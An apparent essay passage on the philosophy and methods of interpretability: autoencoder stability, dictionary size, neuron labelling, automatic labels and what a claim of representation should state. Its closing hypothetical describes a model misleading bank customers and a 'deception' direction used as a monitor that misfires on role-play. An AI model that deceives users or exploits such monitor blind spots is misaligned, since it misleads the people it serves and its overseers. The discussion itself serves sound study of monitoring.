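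To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were spread through the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane but divided it up differently each time, so they recovered a given direction in it only about a quarter of the time. Shared planes can therefore produce the pattern, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that they explain every unstable direction in GPT-2.

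If they are right, the seed changes the single direction but not the region of activation space around it, so a claim about the region would hold across seeds even when a claim about one direction in it would not. Similarly, *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, found a mean cosine of only about 0.35 between matched directions from different seeds, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects are was stable when the physics networks themselves started from different seeds.

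*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from disagreement between runs. If the network has one true set of directions, two autoencoders that disagree can't both have found it, so poor agreement means poor recovery of that set. This holds for the whole set of learned directions, but not necessarily for every part of it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained autoencoders with 160 directions on artificial data made from 80. The best matches for the 80 true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between two whole runs was only 0.77. Each run seems to have found nearly all the true directions, while the spare directions differed between runs.

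### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Researchers do choose the number of directions, often called the dictionary size, and this choice has a larger effect on what they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 directions. Of the 1,536 directions in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less well when this direction was active, so it had apparently left out some information rather than just expressing it differently.

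In other cases, the larger dictionary describes the same information in different units. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. When it sees a blue square, its activation is

$$h = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

A dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, describes $h$ as the sum of two of them. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, describes $h$ with a single direction equal to that sum. Both descriptions are exact, but autoencoder training rewards descriptions with few active directions, so a large dictionary tends to contain "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

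Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on 49,152 directions from a large dictionary. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones they labelled as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the parts' labels, GPT-4o-mini picked the original direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts account for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

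Leask and colleagues don't think that any single dictionary size settles whether there is a feature for Einstein or only a bundle of more general features. They call the choice of size "subjective", recommend trying several and using whichever suits the task, and say they are uncertain whether a unique set of units exists. Dictionary size is a clearer case of dependence on the observer than the random seed, because the choice can depend on the observer's purpose. Someone who wants to stop a model from talking about Einstein has a reason to prefer the larger dictionary, and someone who studies how the model represents scientists may prefer a smaller one.

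Their purposes determine which vehicle they report, but neither can change how GPT-2's later layers respond to the activation. If the later layers responded to Einstein in a way we couldn't predict from the separate parts, that would be evidence for treating Einstein as a unit. The sparsity penalty can't provide such evidence because it is part of the autoencoder, not GPT-2.

### One neuron with several labels

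Researchers can also agree on which vehicle to study and still disagree about what it represents. In 2021, researchers at Google looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events, while the sentences from novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

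Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same thing with other neurons. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four corpora, and noted any pattern the sentences shared. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns changed with the corpus, and a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

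Random directions produced patterns in 82% of the sets, just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and the four corpora occupy different regions. The ten sentences from one corpus that lie furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours, so they often have something in common. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction is a unit the network uses.

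The choice of corpus changed the label given to neuron 221 but not the neuron itself. "Questions about songs" correctly describes the neuron's top sentences from Quora, but the sentences from Wikipedia show that it is wrong as a general claim about the neuron. The difference in labels doesn't mean that the neuron represents songs for one group of researchers and dates for another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several corpora, which would catch many such mistakes.

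Some neurons may be easier to label. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that help predict one specific next token, and suggests that they are more likely to behave the same way in different contexts. The sentences that activated them most came from at least two parts of a mixed corpus. But the paper concedes that a neuron could mislead researchers if it responded strongly in only one kind of text.

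### Testing the labels that language models write

Reading the top sentences for 131,000 directions is impractical, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to write the labels. They can then test a label by using it to predict which passages activate the direction. Paulo and Belrose did this for every direction in two of their autoencoders, using 100 passages that activated the direction and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Labels for directions that appeared with more random seeds scored higher on average.

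So a typical label captures something about when a direction is active, but is often wrong. The test is also fairly easy, because it covers only whether the direction is active, not how strongly. Predicting activations on a new kind of text is harder than predicting them on more of the same, and a label that works well on one corpus may work badly on another, as "questions about songs" would have for neuron 221.

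A label that predicts activations well may still be poor evidence of what a network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic labels could still score highly. This can happen because a random network's activations also depend on its input. If a direction happens to respond to commas, "commas" is an accurate label for it, even though the network has learned nothing about commas.

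Stability across seeds did distinguish the two networks. The share of stable directions was far smaller in the random copy, so Gerasimov and colleagues recommend using stability alongside automatic labels. The labels also contain some evidence of stability, since GPT-5 classified directions as stable or unstable from their labels with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable directions and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

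### A workspace for words

A recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), gets its labels from what the model is about to say. It introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

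Gurnee and colleagues argue that these states work like a global workspace. In neuroscience, this is the small part of the brain's activity that a person can report, reason about and use flexibly, while most processing is automatic. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that a model of the brain by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work.

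Some of these claims depend more on the researchers' vocabulary than others. Whether changing an activation makes the word "Paris" more likely later on is a causal fact about the model that doesn't depend on what anyone calls the activation. The labels also depend less on the researchers than the 171 emotion words did in Anthropic's earlier study, because a language model's outputs are tokens and nobody has to write a list of concepts first.

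But the choice to look for states by their effects on words affects which vehicles the researchers find. A state that makes answers longer or more formal without favouring any particular word would probably be hard to find this way. The choice of contexts matters too, since an activation might have a strong effect in legal documents and hardly any on average.

The phrase "global workspace" depends most on the observer's choice of vocabulary. Experiments can show whether the model can report certain states and use them for several purposes, but the decision to single out these properties and group them under one name comes from a theory of the human brain. Another team could accept every measurement and describe the same states as ready for output. They would then be less likely to ask about conscious experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model,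 says the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Where different searches agree

Separate searches of the same network often find similar features. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia 160M with three different seeds and found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions. Similarity was higher for directions that were active more often, averaging 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest.

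Similar directions also got similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model label each direction in a pair and rate from 1 to 10 how similar the two labels were in meaning. The most similar pairs of directions, 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, and the least similar averaged 1.7. So when two runs find nearly the same direction, it usually gets the same description, at least if one pipeline writes both labels.

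These figures are somewhat inflated, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most agreement. That choice may also help explain why the studies disagree about which autoencoders are most stable. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active directions for each input. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than an older type that penalises the total activity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2, where 81% of the older type's directions were stable in one setting, compared with 52% for TopK. But the older type reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a researcher who wants more stable directions may have to accept a worse description of the network.

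Some methods that have less in common also agree. The five ways of finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 gave similar directions, and researchers could use either description of the Othello board to change the network's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that the models learned very similar features of the board. This suggests that the rules of the game strongly limit which features are useful for predicting moves, though comparing different networks doesn't test how much the observer influences the features found in any one of them.

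The agreement could come from the researchers' choices. The 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 shared their architecture, training text and limit on the number of active directions, so they are more like one observer measuring 96 times than like 96 observers. The random copy of GPT-2 provides partial evidence against this explanation, because if the method alone had produced the stable directions, they should have appeared there too. But a very different method might still find another stable set in the trained network. The five sentiment methods are more varied, but all relied on the same toy reviews.

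### How far the choices reach

None of these choices changed what the networks did. The Othello network's moves were the same before and after Nanda and colleagues renamed the discs, and GPT-2's activations were the same for all 96 autoencoders. Some descriptions were also better than others. No linear probe could accurately tell black discs from white ones, and most of GPT-2's unstable directions had little effect on its predictions.

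The observer has more influence over how to divide the activations into units. Her most direct influence is through dictionary size, because she can pick it to suit her purpose and no size seems to be the right one. For rare features and directions that share a plane, the division may depend on the random seed instead. But for about half the directions in the main GPT-2 experiment, the seed made almost no difference.

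Labels vary more than vehicles. Much of this variation is ordinary error that tests on more text would correct, but some would remain because different labels can fit equally well, as "mine" and "current player" do for the Othello network and "workspace" and "ready for output" might for Claude. Training with more seeds wouldn't help anyone choose between such labels. If the sentiment direction appeared in all 96 runs, that would be good evidence that researchers had found a real vehicle, but the runs would look the same whether it stood for approval or praise.

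## What keeps content ascriptions from being arbitrary, and what should a claim of representation state?

Even if the choice between "approval" and "praise" depends on the people who study the network, they could still get it wrong, because something can depend on an observer without depending on her opinion. Whether a cup is to the left of a plate depends on where the observer is standing, but she can be mistaken about it, for example if she doesn't realise she is looking in a mirror.

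People can also be wrong about rules that people made up. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, imagines a chess player who is about to lose and throws his opponent's queen out of the window. He hasn't broken any law of physics, but he has stopped playing chess, whatever he thinks he is doing. An observer is infallible only about what she stipulates. A researcher who says "I'll call this direction feature 12" can't be wrong, but if she adds that feature 12 is about sentiment, other people can test that claim.

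### Truth relative to a practice

Horowitz, in *Content ascriptions, indeterminacy, and naturalism*, holds that no state has content in itself, not even a human thought. On his view, an ascription of content is true or false only relative to a practice of ascribing content. In an example he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker believes only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it. When she says "Gödel", she refers to Gödel if the practice follows the causal history of the name, and to Schmidt if it follows the description she has in mind. Horowitz thinks that each answer is right relative to its practice, and that without a practice the name refers to no one. One can accept this view of content for a network's hidden states without accepting it for human thoughts.

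He argues that content ascriptions must have truth conditions of some kind, because we call them true or false and know roughly what would make them so. If these conditions aren't absolute, they are relative to a practice. But this sets a low standard, because a label can conform to a strict practice and still be worthless. Astrologers, for example, agree on how to cast a horoscope and can catch each other's mistakes, but nobody can learn anything about the future from the result.

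Interpretability researchers can ask for more than conformity. Suppose a laboratory reports that a direction stands for sentiment. Other laboratories with the same weights can recompute the projections on the same texts to catch calculation errors. They can also repeat the procedure with their own reviews to see whether the result depended on the first laboratory's wording. And they can test predictions that weren't used to choose the label. For example, they might predict that a restaurant review will score low if "great" appears in it only in "a great deal of grease". If the review scores high, the first laboratory should revise the label, perhaps to "words of praise". Predictions based on the new label could also turn out to be false.

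The practice also needs a rule about which failures count against the label. Coelho Mollo points out in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that a system can compute incorrectly only if what it does can differ from what it is supposed to do. If you type "a" and your word processor shows "s", the program has made an error, because its designers intended something else. Nobody designed the sentiment direction to do anything, so when a sarcastic review gets a high score, researchers can say either that the network misrepresented the review or that their label is wrong. If they can choose after seeing the result, they can keep the label whatever the test shows. They could avoid this by stating beforehand, for instance, that they will give up the label if more than a fifth of sarcastic reviews score as praise.

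### Choosing the scheme before the answer

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask how many there are, she can't answer until she knows whether you mean cards or packs. There may be fifty-two cards and one pack, so the answer depends on which you choose to count, but once you have chosen, the pile determines the answer.

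Curtis-Trudel treats computation the same way. A physical system implements a computational model only relative to a labelling scheme, which combines two functions:

$$L = a \circ g$$

The grouping function $g$ sorts the system's physical states into types, and the assignment function $a$ gives each type a mathematical value. For the sentiment direction, $g$ might separate projections above a threshold from those below it, and $a$ might assign 1 to the upper group and 0 to the lower. Once researchers have fixed $g$ and $a$, experiments can show whether the network computes a given function under that scheme.

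Researchers can have good reasons for choosing one scheme over another. Curtis-Trudel says the choice depends on their knowledge of the system, their available techniques, and the standards and aims they accept. Engineers design digital circuits to settle at either a low or a high voltage, so it makes sense to group the circuits' states into low and high. He considers the right scheme for a brain an open empirical question. Trained networks are more like brains in this respect, because nobody designed the boundaries between their hidden states.

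Fixing a scheme is not enough, however. Curtis-Trudel discusses Putnam's argument that a rock implements every simple automaton under some labelling. He says that if the labels have the rock passing through states A, B and A, we can correctly predict that it will go from B back to A, so the description is unilluminating but not trivial. But the prediction succeeds only because somebody used the rock's sequence of states to assign the labels.

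Schweizer better explains the problem with such cases, which is that the mapping is *ex post facto*, since we need to know the answer to construct it. A useful mapping lets us read off results we didn't put in, as a calculator gives us sums we have never worked out. The flexible maps that fitted an untrained Pythia model seem to fall between the two, since they worked on new sentences but not on new names.

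Schweizer concludes that computation is a matter of convention and that there is no deep fact about whether a device "really" computes. He still accepts predictive success as an objective criterion. A laboratory can label directions by any convention, but it can't decide whether the convention will predict anything.

Coelho Mollo argues that accounts like Schweizer's either stop needing a perspective or become implausible. A similar dilemma arises for labels. If predictions determine whether "sentiment" is correct, the network alone seems to determine the content, and if they don't, the label looks arbitrary. Frege's example of a pack of cards suggests a reply. Once someone asks how many cards there are, the cards determine the answer, fifty-two, but they don't determine whether to ask about cards or packs.

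Coelho Mollo considers it harmless to say that scientists need methods and interests to learn about the world. He argues against the stronger claim that what a system computes depends on someone's perspective. If a hidden state's content is purely interpretive, that content does depend on someone's perspective, but the state's activations and their effects do not.

### Labels that shorten a description

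The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to compare perspectives. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, we might expect a chess program to defend its queen because it "wants" to win. Schweizer, whose view is partly modelled on Dennett's, says such beliefs are devices for calculation, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. We could ascribe beliefs to a stone too, but that wouldn't help us predict what it does.

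Dennett later argued that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. Suppose that the projections of 10,000 reviews onto a direction are high for half of them and low for the other half. Listing which are which takes 10,000 bits. If a label predicts this correctly for a share $q$ of the reviews, we can instead state the label and list the exceptions, which takes about

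$$10{,}000 \times \big[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

bits, plus a little for the label itself. If "approval" is right for 90% of the reviews, the exceptions take about 4,690 bits. If "praise" is right for 88%, they take about 5,290. "Written on a Tuesday" would be right for about half and save nothing. So approval and praise are both real patterns in these projections, and the day of the week is not. Dennett allows two observers to use different patterns in the same data if they tolerate different kinds of exceptions.

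Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also define structure by how far it lets us compress a description. But they require an explanation to compress the data in a way people can follow, since a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand its contents. Unlike Dennett, they expect a trained network to contain one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to match layer by layer. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the small XOR networks that fit many algorithms equally well.

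A short description doesn't establish that a direction is *about* sentiment, since a thermometer reading can shorten a description of ice-cream sales without being about them. Dennett would say that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. But his criterion applies to a whole system, such as a chatbot, and a single direction doesn't believe or want anything. The criterion is therefore more useful for choosing labels than for explaining what gives a hidden state its content.

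### Labels in scientific models

Many philosophers of science think that users help make a model represent its target. In an epidemic model, for example, one variable stands for the number of infected people because modellers use it that way, and the model can still get the number wrong. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that scientists who apply generic deep networks usually leave out the activities that would give a model's parts their meaning. They put in data and read off a prediction without saying what the weights or hidden units stand for.

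Kieval takes a list of requirements from Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord. Before scientists can justifiably draw a conclusion about a target from a model, they have to

- derive a result from the model,
- interpret the model's parts in light of what they know about the target,
- judge whether this interpretation can answer their question,
- justify their measurements, and
- make sure that no known facts undermine the conclusion.

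According to Kieval, users of generic networks satisfy several of these requirements but not the one about interpreting the parts. He thinks a well-chosen architecture can partly make up for this. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has constraints that make its estimated distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality:

$$d(i,k) \leq d(i,j) + d(j,k)$$

Distances in space always do. Building in such knowledge gives scientists some reason to think the network's internal representations track real structure, even if they can't say what any one of them represents.

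Kieval is asking whether a network represents something like a protein or the weather for the scientists who use it. He says that probes and patching are directed at the wrong target for this purpose, because they mainly explain the network itself. For interpretability researchers, the network is the right target. They also routinely divide it into parts and say what each part stands for, so the activity that Kieval misses elsewhere is not missing from their work. (He sets aside networks that cognitive scientists use as models of the brain, where researchers compare layers with brain areas.)

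His complaint about the lack of agreed norms applies better to interpretability. Researchers use different dictionary sizes, texts and measures of success, and they have no common rule for deciding when a label has failed.

The comparison with models also has a limit. A researcher's labeled circuit diagram is a model of the network, and it represents the network because she uses it to. That doesn't make the network's states represent anything, just as drawing a map of a coastline doesn't make the coastline stand for something. Users can give a direction content in the way they give it to a model's variable only if they use the direction itself to learn about something else, as the engineer does when reading it to find angry customers. Kieval says that the user of a network's learned representations is the network, not the scientists. If so, the content of a hidden state might not come from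 a scientific practice at all.

### When the standards themselves are in doubt

A field could pass all its own tests and still describe networks in the wrong terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research can succeed only if people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They call this conjecture Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument that it is true. It would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which people couldn't grasp even with effort and good explanations. If $C_M$ contains the machine's concepts, $C_H$ those that people understand and $C_A$ the alien ones, then

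$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

Two laboratories might agree on the label "sentiment" only because it is the closest English word for what each of them found. Replication wouldn't reveal this, especially if both use sparse autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses this method already assumes that features are linear and that few are active at once.

The laboratories could still find, by the field's own standards, that their vocabulary is missing something if their label often fails to predict when the direction is active. Those failures wouldn't identify a better word, and there may not be one. But researchers can change their vocabulary, as Nanda and colleagues did when they described Othello discs as "mine" and "yours".

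If the label "sentiment" is correct relative to one community's practice and incorrect relative to another's, the two communities don't contradict each other, and it is unclear what they have to argue about. But both study the same weights, so if one community's label implies that certain texts will score high, the other can check this without accepting the label.

If both labels fit the measurements, researchers can still compare them in other ways. According to *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* (2022), scientists can choose between computational descriptions by the same means they use to confirm physical hypotheses. This is plausible if, say, one label needs many more exceptions than the other. This approach doesn't help with the threshold unit that computes OR or AND, because those two descriptions are equally simple.

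Interpretability may also be too young to have standards that could give anything content. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* points out that researchers borrowed many of their methods from cognitive science, along with some of that field's assumptions. Its author asks whether existing theories of representation can be applied to AI systems unchanged, need revision, or must be replaced, and thinks applying them unchanged is unlikely to work. Revising them would require an account of how a network can represent the world through text that people wrote, and a completely new theory might no longer justify the borrowed methods.

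If standards determine content, content is unsettled wherever the standards are. Horowitz would accept this, because he doesn't find gaps in a complicated human practice puzzling. A researcher who needs an answer now can state her own test along with her label, so that others can show if the label fails it. They may still disagree about whether the test was a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even in fields with long-established methods, people can accept the same data and disagree about whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

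### What the claim should state

"The network represents X" leaves out most of what a critic needs to know. A more complete claim would have the form "On these inputs, this vehicle represents X for this purpose, given these permitted maps and this test". For the sentiment direction in GPT-2, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | the projection of the first layer's activation at the adjective onto one specified direction |
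| Inputs | short English film reviews, including sarcastic ones |
| Permitted alignment maps | a linear projection with one threshold, both fixed before the test |
| Test of the label | the label predicts the side of the threshold for at least 85% of new reviews by other authors, and every miss counts against it |
| Purpose | to explain how the model tells favourable reviews from unfavourable ones |

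A claim of representation should specify the vehicle, because two teams that use the same word may have found different ones. It should also specify the inputs, since a label can be right for questions on Quora and wrong for text from Wikipedia, as it was for a neuron in BERT. If the claim doesn't limit the maps, a sufficiently flexible one may perform the computation attributed to the network. The researcher should also fix the test in advance, so that she can't reinterpret cases that don't fit the claim as errors by the network.

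The researcher's purpose determines how much detail is enough and where to draw boundaries, for example whether neutral reviews go with favourable or unfavourable ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise account than someone who wants to make its answers friendlier. But a label that is right for only 60% of the new reviews fails the test, whatever the researcher's purpose.

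A researcher who thinks the direction has original content should also say what gives it that content, such as what training selected it to do. Her purpose may then explain why she studies the direction, but not what it represents.

### One direction, two labels

Suppose two teams study the same language model. The first works for a bank with a customer service chatbot. It compares honest answers with answers the model gave when instructed to mislead the customer, finds a direction that separates them, and calls it "deception". The second works for a games studio. It compares plain answers with answers in which the model plays a character, and calls the direction it finds "role-play". Suppose also that the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.95, so the teams have found nearly the same vehicle.

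Both sets of examples mixed two properties. When the bank's team told the model to mislead customers, it also told the model to act a part. The studio's characters repeatedly said things that the model would deny if asked plainly. The teams therefore write new examples that separate the two properties and measure the average projection for each kind.

| | The reader would be misled | The reader would not be misled |
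|---|---|---|
| The model speaks as itself | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| The model plays a character | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The projection is high both when the model plays a character without misleading anyone and when it lies as itself, so "deception" and "role-play" are each wrong as a general label for the direction. When the teams force the projection down to 0.1, the model usually stops lying to customers and usually drops its character, so it uses the direction in both situations.

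The bank's team now limits its claim to the bank's chatbot, which never plays characters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are misleading, and the projection is high for 90% of the misleading answers and 0.1% of the honest ones. A monitor that flags every answer with a high projection will flag about 100 answers, and about 90 of them will be misleading, so "deception" is a good label for the projection on these inputs.

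Another company installs the same monitor in a general-purpose assistant. Of its 10,000 answers, 100 are misleading, 900 are harmless role-play, and 9,000 are neither. If the projection is high for 90% of the role-play too, and again for 0.1% of the rest, the monitor raises

$$90 + 810 + 9 = 909$$

alarms, of which only about one in ten is for a misleading answer. The direction and its effects haven't changed, but "deception" is now a bad label for what the monitor detects. The studio can still call the direction "role-play" in its games, where nobody is misled.

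Experiments can settle several of the teams' disagreements, but not all of them.

| What the teams disagree about | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| whether they found the same direction | comparing the directions and their effects |
| whether it responds to lies without role-play | examples that separate the two |
| whether "deception" works for a general-purpose assistant | checking a sample of its alarms |
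| whether one character's lie to another counts as "deception" | what the team needs the word for |
| how many false alarms are worth one more caught lie | the cost of each mistake |

The last two depend partly on facts that experiments can establish. If the bank raises the threshold, an experiment can show how many lies the monitor will miss and how many false alarms it will avoid. The bank then has to decide whether avoiding those false alarms is worth missing those lies, and the studio could reasonably choose differently with the same figures.

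If the direction has original content, both teams might be wrong about what it represents, even if each label works for the team that uses it. They could retrain a small version of the model on text without fiction and see whether a similar direction still forms. If it does, that would count against the view that training selected the direction only for role-play. The bank could keep using its monitor whatever the result.
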